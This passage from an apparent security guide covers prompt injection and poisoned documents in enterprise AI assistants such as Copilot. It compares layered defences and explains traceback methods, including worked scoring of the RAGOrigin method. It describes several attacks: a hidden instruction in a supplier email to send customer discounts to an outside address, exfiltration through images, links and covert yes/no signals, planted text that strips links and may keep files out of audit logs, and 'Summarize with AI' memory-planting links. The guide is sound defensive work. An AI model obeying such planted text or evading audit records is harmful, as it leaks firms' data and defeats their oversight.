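Missed attacks are the greater concern, because an attacker can try again. If a detector stops 95 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 14 gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 per cent. Reddy and Gujral record that the EchoLeak email evaded Microsoft's classifier, and AppOmni's test attacks on ServiceNow succeeded with its protection switched on. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who adapt their attacks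 to the defence have defeated many published filters, including trained detectors and second models that monitor the first.

Models have become better at resisting prompt injection, and most of those in Nakibly's study ignored every planted text. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against prompt injection one-sixth as often as a model it released four months earlier. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and the ratio doesn't show how many attacks still succeed.

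Slack gives no test results for its filters, and Google's business platform for agents relies partly on checking proposed actions against the user's request.

These detectors are trained to recognise instructions, so they are not meant to catch a plain falsehood. "Jacket revenue in the north fell by 65 per cent" has the same form as Alice's true sentence, with "fell" in place of "rose". A filter cannot tell from the wording which one is right, so it would need to look up the revenue.

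The vendors' definitions also leave this case out. Microsoft's email scanner targets attempts to steal information, discover an assistant's tools or expose its standing instructions. In its 2025 post, Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as data theft or an action the user didn't intend. False bank details for a supplier fit neither description, although they could cost the firm more than a leaked email. Defending against them means limiting who can write about payments, checking figures against the accounts, and showing Bob both versions when documents disagree.

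### Information flow control in one request

Information flow control limits what the assistant can do if the model obeys the planted text. The software labels each piece of data with its integrity and with the people who may read it, then checks every action against the labels. In an invented example, Bob asks his assistant to summarise this week's email from the zip supplier, add the firm's zip orders for last quarter and send the result to Alice.

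1. The software records from Bob's own words that he wants a message sent to Alice.
2. The assistant fetches the supplier's email, which the software labels untrusted and readable by anyone. The email hides an instruction to send the firm's customer discounts to an outside address.
3. The assistant fetches the order file, which the software labels trusted and readable only by the sales division.
4. Everything the model writes from now on takes the lower integrity and the narrower readership of its sources: untrusted, sales division only.
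5. The model proposes to send the summary to Alice. She works in sales and Bob named her, so the software allows it.
6. The model obeys the hidden instruction and proposes to send the discounts outside. Bob requested no such message, and the address doesn't belong to anyone in sales, so the software blocks it.

The fourth step applies the low-water mark to integrity and the intersection rule of Bhatt and colleagues to readership.

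The software doesn't have to find the instruction in the email. But if the email falsely claims that zip prices will rise by 20 per cent, the summary Alice receives will repeat the claim. The label can stay attached to the message, so she can at least see that it draws on outside text. If Bob had asked the assistant to do whatever the supplier wanted, every step would depend on untrusted text and the software would have to keep asking him for approval.

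*Information-flow control*, a June 2026 Microsoft article by researcher Santiago Zanella-Béguelin, argues for such rules. He argues that a planted instruction or the model's own mistake can make an agent do anything it can do for a user. Microsoft has built a research system of this kind called FIDES.

Tests of two systems from 2026 give an idea of how much defences interfere with an assistant's work. SEAgent, by Ji and colleagues, labels each agent, tool and database, tracks the flow of information among them, and applies rules to block an action, allow it or ask the user. None of the attacks in the tests succeeded, and the agent completed as many tasks as an unprotected one. Ji and colleagues compared it with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that separates an agent's tools and has a language model plan their use. IsolateGPT lowered task success by up to 34 per cent and raised false alarms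 on up to 20 per cent of tasks that needed several tools.

The perfect score comes from Ji and colleagues' tests of their own system on published sets of attacks. They count an attack as successful only when the agent takes an action the user's request didn't need, so an assistant that told Bob the wrong revenue would pass. The system also assumes that the tools are trustworthy.

FlowSeal addresses disclosure. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) showed how an outsider can get private information from someone's agent through ordinary requests, with no planted commands. In one attack, the outsider creates a shared page and leaves a section for the agent to fill in. In another, the outsider asks the agent to clean up a list of true and invented records, and learns which are true from the entries it refuses to delete. When the defence consisted of careful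 written instructions to the model, these attacks and a third leaked 43.8 to 75.6 per cent of the sensitive items.

FlowSeal labels records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share, whether or not the model recognises a privacy problem. With FlowSeal, leakage fell to between 0 and 3.3 per cent, and agents completed 72.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent under the best alternative defence. In a live test with Gmail and Notion, the clean-up attack leaked 34.7 per cent of items under another defence and none under FlowSeal. But Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their study, partly because newer models resist it better, so these figures don't show how FlowSeal would handle an EchoLeak email.

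SEAgent and FlowSeal are research systems. A firm can adopt their rules in agents it builds, but it can't add them inside a finished product such as Copilot, so it has to ask the vendor what rules already apply there.

### Links, images and tools

Even without full information flow control, a firm can close the channels that carry data out. Microsoft's list of these channels includes images, links and tools that send data, as well as covert signals, meaning any effect an outsider can observe, such as whether the assistant opened a certain page. Each such event conveys a yes or a no, so 14 are enough for any four-digit code, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and there are 10,000 such codes.

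Microsoft blocked the image channel in Copilot after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported it, and later blocked certain untrusted links. Blocking a channel gives deterministic protection against leaks through that channel, like the filter in Dhuri's tests of coding agents.

Finding every channel is difficult. Atlassian's Rovo could still open web addresses with web search turned off, so an administrator should repeat the test for each setting, using a harmless page.

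A setting can also give less protection than its name suggests. Microsoft offers a rule that stops Copilot from searching the web when a prompt contains sensitive information such as card numbers. The rule checks only what the user typed, so it wouldn't stop a planted instruction from making Copilot search the web for a card number found in a file.

Closing channels also does nothing about Eve's false figure.

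### Human approval

In the last layer, Copilot requires a user to start or approve privileged actions and actions that could change content or send it out. When Copilot in Outlook drafts an email, for example, the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft says this can be very effective but gives no figures, and admits that it makes the product less convenient.

Approval has the same base-rate problem as scanning. If an employee is asked to approve 40 actions a day and one in 2,000 is harmful, she sees about one harmful action every 50 working days, among 1,999 harmless ones. If the firm asks for approval only for payments, changes to access rights and messages to new outside addresses, she may see two requests a day and have time to read them.

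Approval can also fail because the data is disguised, like the meeting date in Bhatt and colleagues' work, or because it leaves before the person decides, as in PromptArmor's test of Notion. A person approving a figure needs something to check it against, so the approval screen should show the source document next to the figure.

### Defences against five threats

The table rates each layer by its mechanism and the available tests. "Strong" means that a correctly configured defence removes most of the risk it applies to.

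| Defence | False content | Hidden instructions | Data theft | Altered custom assistants | Self-copying text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower sources | Strong, except against the remaining writers | Strong, except against the remaining writers | Helps, because planted text rarely gets in | Strong with frozen files and few editors | Helps if drafts wait for review |
| Scanning on entry | No effect | Stops known wordings | Stops some attempts | Weak, because instructions belong there | Stops known wordings |
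| Marking retrieved text | No effect | Helps | Helps | No effect on the maker's instructions | Helps |
| Detection at question time | No effect | Helps, but attackers can retry | Helps, but attackers can retry | Weak | Helps, but attackers can retry |
| Information flow control | Shows the source at best | Blocks the resulting actions | Strong if the labels are right | Limits what the assistant can do | Strong if it labels every saved file |
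| Limits on links, images and tools | No effect | Limits the harm | Strong for each closed channel | Stops theft but not bad advice | Little effect on shared files |
| Human approval | Strong if the person checks the accounts | Helps with actions | Misses disguised data | Strong if someone reads each change | Helps before a file enters the index |

Four of the seven layers do nothing to stop false content, including all three that a firm might buy as an "AI filter". If an organisation spends its whole budget on detecting injections, any employee can still carry out the easiest attack, which is planting false content.

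### An order of work for a small organisation

A firm with 30 employees and no security staff should start with measures that need little maintenance.

1. Move the few documents that direct money or set prices into a library with two or three editors. For most small firms this takes an afternoon.
2. Switch off connections, web access and sharing of custom assistants that nobody needs, and test that they are off.
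3. Exclude external email from the assistants of people who don't need it there. Everyone else relies on the email scanner, if the firm's licence includes it.
4. Require a telephone call to a known number before anyone acts on new bank details, whatever the assistant says.
5. Run the marker-fact test twice a year and after a change of model.

Such a firm shouldn't scan all its old files. At the same 0.5 per cent rate, scanning 50,000 documents would produce 250 false alarms and might not find any planted content.

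### An order of work for a large organisation

With 5,000 employees, nobody knows every site or assistant, so the work starts with an inventory. A security team might proceed as follows:

1. Audit who can write to the sources behind payments, prices, safety rules and access rights, and narrow those first.
2. Close outward channels across the whole tenant, including those of connected products.
3. Set the treatment of outside content by group. License the email scanner for shared mailboxes that strangers can write to.
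4. Find the custom assistants that many people use or that act under their maker's login, and put them through the publication checklist.
5. Add scanning of stored files only after deciding how many hours a week reviewers have. If they have ten hours and each alarm takes three minutes, they can read 200 a week, and the ranking has to choose those 200.
6. Give an agent the firm has built the power to send, pay or delete only when rules outside the model check each action.
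7. Pay testers to adapt their attacks to the firm's own defences, and repeat the tests when a vendor replaces the model. Microsoft makes available an outside assessment of Copilot, which can show the testers what others have already tried.

A large organisation may prefer to start with the scanner, because it can buy one in a week, while the audit may take months and involve every department. If it starts there, it should use the scanner on incoming email, where quarantine is automatic, and leave the 2 million stored files until the audit has identified the ones that matter.

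## Finding, removing and tracing a poisoned document

Some planted text will get past every layer of defence. Bob may read in Copilot that fleece jacket revenue in the north fell by 65 per cent, check the accounts and find that it rose. If he complains to Eve's manager, the manager may simply delete her memo. That would stop some of the harm, but it would leave the firm unable to say who else had read the figure or whether other files repeat it. A safer order of work is:

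1. Record the question and the answer word for word, with the user, the time, the program and any earlier messages in the same chat.
2. Save the sources before anyone deletes or edits them, including each file's version history and the relevant logs.
3. Find the text that caused the answer.
4. Remove it from the file store, the shared index and any custom assistant that holds a copy.
5. Find everyone who received an affected answer.
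6. Find the files and decisions based on those answers.
7. Ask the same questions again.

If the false text concerns something urgent, such as a supplier's bank details, the firm should first phone the people who make payments. It should also restrict access to the suspect file so that only the investigator can open it. This preserves the file's history, and the assistant stops using the file to answer colleagues once the index has the new permissions.

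Bob shouldn't rely on asking Copilot where the figure came from, because that question starts a new search, which may return different passages from the ones used for the first answer.

### What the logs record

Microsoft records Copilot's activity in Purview, its product for compliance and data protection. According to Microsoft's documentation in 2025, each log entry lists the user, the time, the program, and the files, emails or sites that Copilot accessed, with their sensitivity labels. One field shows whether Copilot detected planted instructions in an accessed item, and another shows whether the user's message looked like an attempt to bypass the safeguards.

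The audit entry doesn't contain the text of the question or the answer. Microsoft stores that text in the user's mailbox, where an authorised investigator can search for it with separate tools. The standard service keeps audit entries for 180 days, so a firm that discovers a false figure after eight months may have lost the record of who received it.

An empty field for planted instructions doesn't clear a file, because Microsoft's detector can miss instructions and isn't looking for false figures.

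The list of accessed files has also been incomplete. In August 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, reported that he could keep a file out of the log entry by asking Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it. He had told Microsoft in July. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and repaired it in August, but told him it didn't plan to notify customers. Firms that keep logs for years should therefore treat entries from before the repair as possibly incomplete.

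This gap mattered for planted text as well as for dishonest employees. In the 2024 tests of Copilot, an instruction in Eve's file removed the link from the answer. If such an instruction also kept the file out of the log, the investigator would have lost both the link and the log record. Korman, however, tested a user's request, not a planted instruction. A firm can check its present log in a few minutes by asking Copilot about a harmless file, telling it to leave out the link, and looking for the file in the log entry.

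Other vendors record different things. Notion, for instance, keeps audit logs of what each agent does, and a tester should find out whether those logs list the pages an agent read or only the changes it made.

A firm that builds its own assistant can record much more. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, have the software save four things with each answer:

- the ranked list of retrieved passages, with their identifiers
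- the passages that actually went to the model, since some may not fit
- the complete text that the model received, and its reply
- the position of each passage within that text

With this record, an investigator can rerun the incident even if the files have since changed. The record also contains every confidential passage the assistant has used, so only a few people should have access to it, and the firm needs a date for deleting it.

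### Judging one passage at a time

An investigator who has Bob's answer and its sources still has to work out which source caused the answer. This is traceback, which Tran and colleagues treat as the last of four stages at which a firm can defend a RAG system, after retrieval, reranking and writing the answer.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest method, RAGForensics, which starts from the question and the wrong answer. The software retrieves the top K passages for the question and gives them one by one to a language model, which judges whether each would lead a reader to that answer, regardless of whether the passage is true. The software sets aside the flagged passages, searches again and has the model judge the replacements, until it has K passages that the model has not flagged.

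The repeated search matters because removing one false memo may let another take its place. If the judge flags three of the first five passages, the next search returns three the assistant hadn't used, and one of those could be Eve's spare copy.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on three public question sets and three attacks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination and K = 5. It missed at most 3.2 per cent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 per cent of the genuine ones. When attackers adapted their texts to mislead the judge, these maximums rose to 4.7 and 4.3 per cent.

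The method did much worse against attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer, as Eve's false confidentiality warning did. In a later retest by Zhang and colleagues, largely the same team, RAGForensics missed between 54 and 87 per cent of the planted texts across four such attacks and two question sets. The team attributes this to instructions in the texts, which misled the judging model as they had misled the assistant. An investigator who uses a language model to check suspect files therefore needs to read some of the passages it clears.

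### RAGOrigin, worked by hand

RAGOrigin, the later method, first sets how far down the search results to look, then scores every passage in that range. It doesn't rely on a model's judgement of each passage.

Suppose Bob asked how fleece jackets sold in the north last quarter, and the assistant uses five passages per answer. The software ranks the firm's passages by similarity to his question and takes them in batches of five. It has the assistant's model answer the question from each batch, and a second model compares the reply with the wrong answer Bob reported. The software stops when half the batches have failed to reproduce that answer.

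In this invented case, the first batch again produces "fell by 65 per cent", and the second produces no figure for the quarter. Because one of the two batches has failed, the software stops with ten passages.

It then measures three things about each passage u:

- ES(u), the similarity between the passage and the question, as the search measures it.
- SC(u), how well a small language model predicts the words of the question after reading the passage.
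- GC(u), how well the same model predicts the words of the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question.

The last two are average log-probabilities, which are negative numbers that come closer to zero as the words become more predictable. To combine the three, the software expresses each as a distance from the average of the ten passages, in standard deviations, and takes the mean:

z(x) = (x − average) / standard deviation

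RS(u) = [z(ES) + z(SC) + z(GC)] / 3

If the ten similarities average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and Eve's memo scores 0.87, its first value is (0.87 − 0.70) / 0.10, or 1.7. The full set might look like this:

| Rank | Passage | z(ES) | z(SC) | z(GC) | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eve's memo | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.60 |
| 2 | Eve's regional note, with the same figure | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.30 |
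| 3 | Bob's market summary, which copied the figure | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.10 |
| 4 | Alice's memo | 0.4 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Quarterly accounts | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.27 |
| 6 | Last year's jacket report | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.53 |
| 7 | Price list | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.63 |
| 8 | Complaints summary | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.73 |
| 9 | Zip supplier's contract | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | −0.93 |
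| 10 | Marketing plan | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.00 |

Finally, the software splits the scores into two groups so that each score is as close as possible to its own group's average. The top three scores average 1.33 and the other seven average −0.57. Alice's score of 0.10 is below the midpoint between those averages, 0.38, so it belongs to the lower group. The software flags the top three, which are Eve's two files and Bob's summary.

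Flagging Bob's summary is correct, although he did nothing wrong. If the firm deleted only Eve's files, the assistant could still give the false answer based on his summary.

Alice's memo shows how an office differs from the laboratory. It matches the question almost as well as the false files do, and it scores higher than Bob's summary on the second measure. Only the third measure clearly separates the two. If Alice had written a correction that quoted the false figure, its score on the third measure would probably have been higher, and the software might have flagged it. So somebody who knows the subject has to read each flagged passage before the firm removes it.

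### How well RAGOrigin did

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven question sets and 15 attacks. In the main tests, with five sets and nine attacks, it wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of the genuine texts and missed at most 1 per cent of the planted ones. It did about as well with a collection of 16.7 million texts. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees.

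A 3 per cent error rate causes far fewer false alarms here than in a scan of a whole archive, because the software examines only a few passages. With seven genuine passages per incident, it would wrongly flag about one passage for every five incidents.

RAGOrigin needs to examine more passages than the assistant used. When limited to the top five, it missed 35 to 80 per cent of the planted texts in six of the nine attacks. One likely reason is that it always sorts passages into two groups, planted and genuine, so it labels some as genuine even when all five are planted.

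The same design also produces a higher-scoring group when the answer is wrong but nothing was planted, so the investigator first has to establish whether a stored text caused the error. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error comes from the model's training. This test identified 97 per cent of such errors on public questions.

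The check is of little use for questions about last quarter's jacket sales, because the model never learned those figures. RAGForensics suits the office better here. It removes the flagged texts and runs the question again, and if the wrong answer remains, the error is not classed as an attack. But a changed answer shows only that the removed text affected the result, so this test can't distinguish Alice's forgotten draft from Eve's memo.

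### RAGCharacter, for locating the sentence

Deleting a whole file may remove an otherwise sound report along with one bad sentence. Cui and Liu's method, RAGCharacter, tries to find the bad sentence itself. Using the saved record of the incident, it hides part of the text the model received and has the model answer again. If the wrong answer disappears, the hidden part contributed to it.

The search starts with tests that need less computation and moves to those that need more. The software first hides the wrong answer's wording in the highest-ranked passage that contains it. If the model still gives that answer, the software hides whole passages, then sentences within the most influential passage, then phrases, and finally halves the phrase repeatedly to find the shortest stretch that affects the answer. The limits are five passages, five sentences, 12 phrases and six cuts, so one round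 needs roughly 30 extra answers. The software can run three rounds, though Cui and Liu say the first test often suffices. They don't give a price per incident.

They scored the method by how well the characters it marked matched the planted ones. If the planted sentence has 40 characters and the software marks 50, including 36 of those 40, the two sets together cover 54 characters and the overlap is 36 out of 54, or 67 per cent. The other 14 marked characters, 28 per cent of the 50, are not part of the planted sentence.

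Averaged over six models, the results for five attacks were:

| Question set | Overlap with the planted text | Innocent share of the marked text |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84 to 97% | 0.3 to 13% |
| MS MARCO, built from web searches | 67 to 94% | 0 to 23% |

On the same tests, between 76 and 98 per cent of the text that RAGOrigin and RAGForensics marked was innocent. That comparison is somewhat unfair because both were designed to pick out whole passages. When Cui and Liu added a step to extract a short quotation, the older methods improved but still marked far more innocent text.

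The averages also combine models that behaved differently. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini declined to answer in at least 88 per cent of the poisoned cases, so it gave few wrong answers to trace.

RAGCharacter finds planted text best when the text states the wrong answer openly. It assumes the cause lies in one or a few continuous stretches of text, so it would have more difficulty if Eve spread her claim over several files. It examines only the passages retrieved at the time of the incident. After cleaning a file, the firm has to search again to see whether another bad passage has moved up in the results.

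### Using the methods in an office

All three methods need an honest report of a wrong answer. Suppose Copilot gives Bob the correct rise of 65 per cent and Eve reports that answer as false. The software would look for the text behind it and flag Alice's memo. Zhang and colleagues call this a false-flag attack and recommend that a person verify each case. The firm should compare the reported answer with the accounts before tracing it.

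The published tests used public question sets, where every user searches the same collection. In a firm, permission trimming gives Bob and the investigator different results. An administrator's search, which covers every file, may return passages that Bob's assistant never received, or rank Eve's memo too low to notice. The investigator therefore needs Bob's consent to repeat the search with his access, and needs to allow for any permissions that have changed since. The two older methods were also built for single questions, but an earlier message in Bob's chat may have shaped the answer he received.

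A firm using a bought product can't run RAGOrigin or RAGCharacter as designed, because both need to feed chosen passages to the assistant's model. An investigator can still do the work of RAGForensics by hand, by fetching the passages through Microsoft's retrieval interface and checking whether each one would lead to the answer Bob read. With five or ten passages, this takes less than an hour.

### When the link or the file is missing

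The answer may contain no link, or its link may lead to a file that no longer exists. Several records can still help.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's audit log | Which files the assistant accessed for the answer | Which file changed the answer |
| File's version history | What the text said at the time, and which account saved it | Who was using that account |
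| Recycle bin or backup | The deleted file | Edits made between two backups |
| Mail logs | When a message arrived, and from which address | What the message said |
| Snapshot of the index | The passages as the search held them | Text that entered and left between two snapshots |
| Sign-in records | The device and place from which someone used an account | The person's intentions |

SharePoint normally keeps a deleted file for 93 days. If Eve removed only the sentence, the version history may still contain it, unless someone has deleted the older versions. Index snapshots exist only if the firm runs its own search and saves them. A weekly snapshot would miss a file that Eve stored on Tuesday and deleted on Wednesday, so a log of every passage added to or removed from the index is more useful.

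### Removing the text and finding who read it

Deleting the file is only part of the removal. In the 2024 tests, Copilot could still answer from deleted text for a few minutes. Price Helper may hold an uploaded copy, and an assistant with a memory may have stored the figure from an earlier conversation. After deleting the file, an investigator with Bob's access searches for the exact false wording, and if the search returns it, some copy remains. The firm should also note the removal in its backup records so that nobody restores the file later.

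To find who may have received the false figure, the investigator searches the audit log for every interaction in which an assistant accessed one of the flagged files. In an invented example, the search finds 23 interactions involving 14 people. The investigator then reads the stored replies and finds that only nine, to six people, repeated the false figure. The firm should send those six the correct figure and ask what they did with the old one. If it can't read the replies, it should write to all 14.

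The search for derived files starts from these six people. Searching for "65 per cent" will find exact copies of the figure, but not a presentation that says sales "fell by about two thirds". The investigator should therefore check what the six have saved since they got their answers, and ask whether anyone sent the figure outside the firm. The investigator should also ask what decisions were based on it, because if Bob has already cancelled a jacket order, correcting his market summary won't restore it.

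Then the investigator repeats the original question in Bob's words, from an account with his access and in a new chat each time. They also try a few other wordings and ask about related subjects, such as the other regions, since Eve may have planted more than one falsehood. The answers should give the correct figure, because a refusal would also omit the false one. As in the in-house test, several correct answers in a row don't prove that the problem is fixed, so the investigator should ask again the next day and after a week.

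### The responsible text and the responsible person

Traceback identifies only a passage, but a manager under pressure may treat the listed author of the file containing it as the culprit. In the example, the software flagged Bob's summary for the same good reason as Eve's memo. If Eve had deleted her own files before the investigation, the software would have flagged only Bob's summary.

Putting the copies in date order helps trace the false figure. Version histories may show that it entered Eve's memo on Monday and Bob's summary on Wednesday. But the earliest surviving copy isn't necessarily the origin. Eve may have pasted the figure from a supplier's email or another assistant's answer. A file that has been moved or copied may also carry a new date.

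If the trail stops at Eve's account, the firm still has to check whether Eve was the one using it. Sign-in records might show that somebody saved the memo at three in the morning from a country she has never visited. A normal sign-in doesn't prove it was Eve, because an intruder can work through Eve's computer. The name in an assistant's answer is even weaker evidence, since in 2024 Copilot named Alice as the author of Eve's false report.

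Intent is the hardest to establish, because the person who saved the file may have mistyped a percentage or pasted hidden instructions without noticing. The investigator can report which text caused the answer, which account saved it and when, and wait to accuse anyone until Eve has had a chance to explain.

### Hunting before anyone complains

If the firm waits for Bob to notice a wrong figure, it finds only the errors somebody recognises. It can also search its records for signs of planted text arriving.

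Microsoft's security researchers reported in February 2026 that companies were trying to influence AI assistants' recommendations through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites and in emails. Clicking a button opened the reader's assistant with a request already typed in, which asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In links from 60 days of email traffic, the researchers found more than 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count doesn't show how many assistants stored the instruction or gave different advice because of it.

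An ordinary security team can look for these attacks by searching email and chat records for links that open an AI assistant and contain a pre-written request. The team then checks those requests for words about remembering or trusting a source. When it finds one, it checks who clicked the link and inspects the memory of that person's assistant, because deleting the email would not remove a stored instruction.

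Such a search would miss Eve's memo, because the memo arrives as an ordinary file and contains no instruction. To catch false content, the team can ask the assistant each month for 20 figures that the firm relies on, such as regional revenue and current discounts, and check them against the finance library. A wrong figure starts the incident procedure, even if nobody has acted on it.
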